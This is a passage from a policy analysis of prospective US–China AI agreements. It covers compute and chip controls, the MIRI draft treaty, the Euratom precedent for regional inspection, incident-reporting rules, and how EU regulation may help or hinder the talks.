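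It is also much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than from running it. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to check how people use even small groups of chips.

The draft agreement may already have this problem. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use because they did not consider the models of 2025 catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a dangerous successor. If any model developers already use in their own research meets that definition, an agreement signed today would have to cover its use as well as new training.

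Barnett's reasoning conflicts with the argument about mutual vulnerability. If the two powers will agree only once both are frightened, they may have to wait for AI to become more dangerous, and by then an agreement would be harder to enforce. Waiting could also help, since engineers may build better monitoring devices and an accident may change leaders' minds. But nobody knows whether the fear or the loss of control over chips and algorithms will come first. Barnett therefore favours steps that require little of governments now and let them decide later whether to make an agreement. Governments could start recording where advanced chips go, for example, without agreeing to limit anyone's training.

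### Do regional rules prepare the way?

Nuclear history gives some evidence that a regional inspection system can both hinder and help a global one. Western European countries had their own nuclear inspectors, under Euratom, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They wanted to keep this system during the treaty negotiations, but the Soviet Union objected that American allies would be inspecting themselves. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty that left the article on inspections blank. The eventual compromise allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency to use Euratom's work while checking it independently. The regional system had made the treaty harder to negotiate, but it later provided records and experienced inspectors.

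For AI, domestic rules can contribute most clearly by requiring companies to report accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other about serious incidents, each would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report them. The two countries would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share, and might need technical staff to do this. The EU and California already require such reports. Federal officials could learn from California's system or get some of its information. But neither California nor the EU can make a Chinese company report an accident involving only a model used inside China.

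Negotiators could also use definitions from regional rules, such as the EU's list of systemic risks and its compute threshold, as a starting point for deciding which dangers and models to discuss. These definitions suit an agreement on testing and reporting better than they suit the MIRI draft, which would ban training at compute levels well below the EU's threshold.

Europe would have fewer inspectors to offer than Euratom did. The AI Office has few safety specialists, and their job is to examine models and companies' records. A treaty like the MIRI draft would mainly need people who can find chips and check what they are being used for. But if Chinese companies answer the office's formal questions, the office will learn something about how to compare safety information from American and Chinese companies.

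There is strong evidence that regional rules provoke resistance when European law affects American companies. Trump has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules, and in Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He was referring to international rules in general, not the AI Act. The day after the summit's bilateral meeting, he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. He seems to object less to shared rules than to rules that other governments write for American companies.

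There is little sign that European law has held back the talks between Washington and Beijing. Chips, trade and disagreements within the Trump administration better explain their slow progress. European rules could still do harm, as Leicht worries, if American politicians came to see every safety test as a European idea.

In November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both governments already examine some models before release, so a common test of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would be less demanding for them than a cap on training. But each country could still develop more dangerous models and use them in secret.
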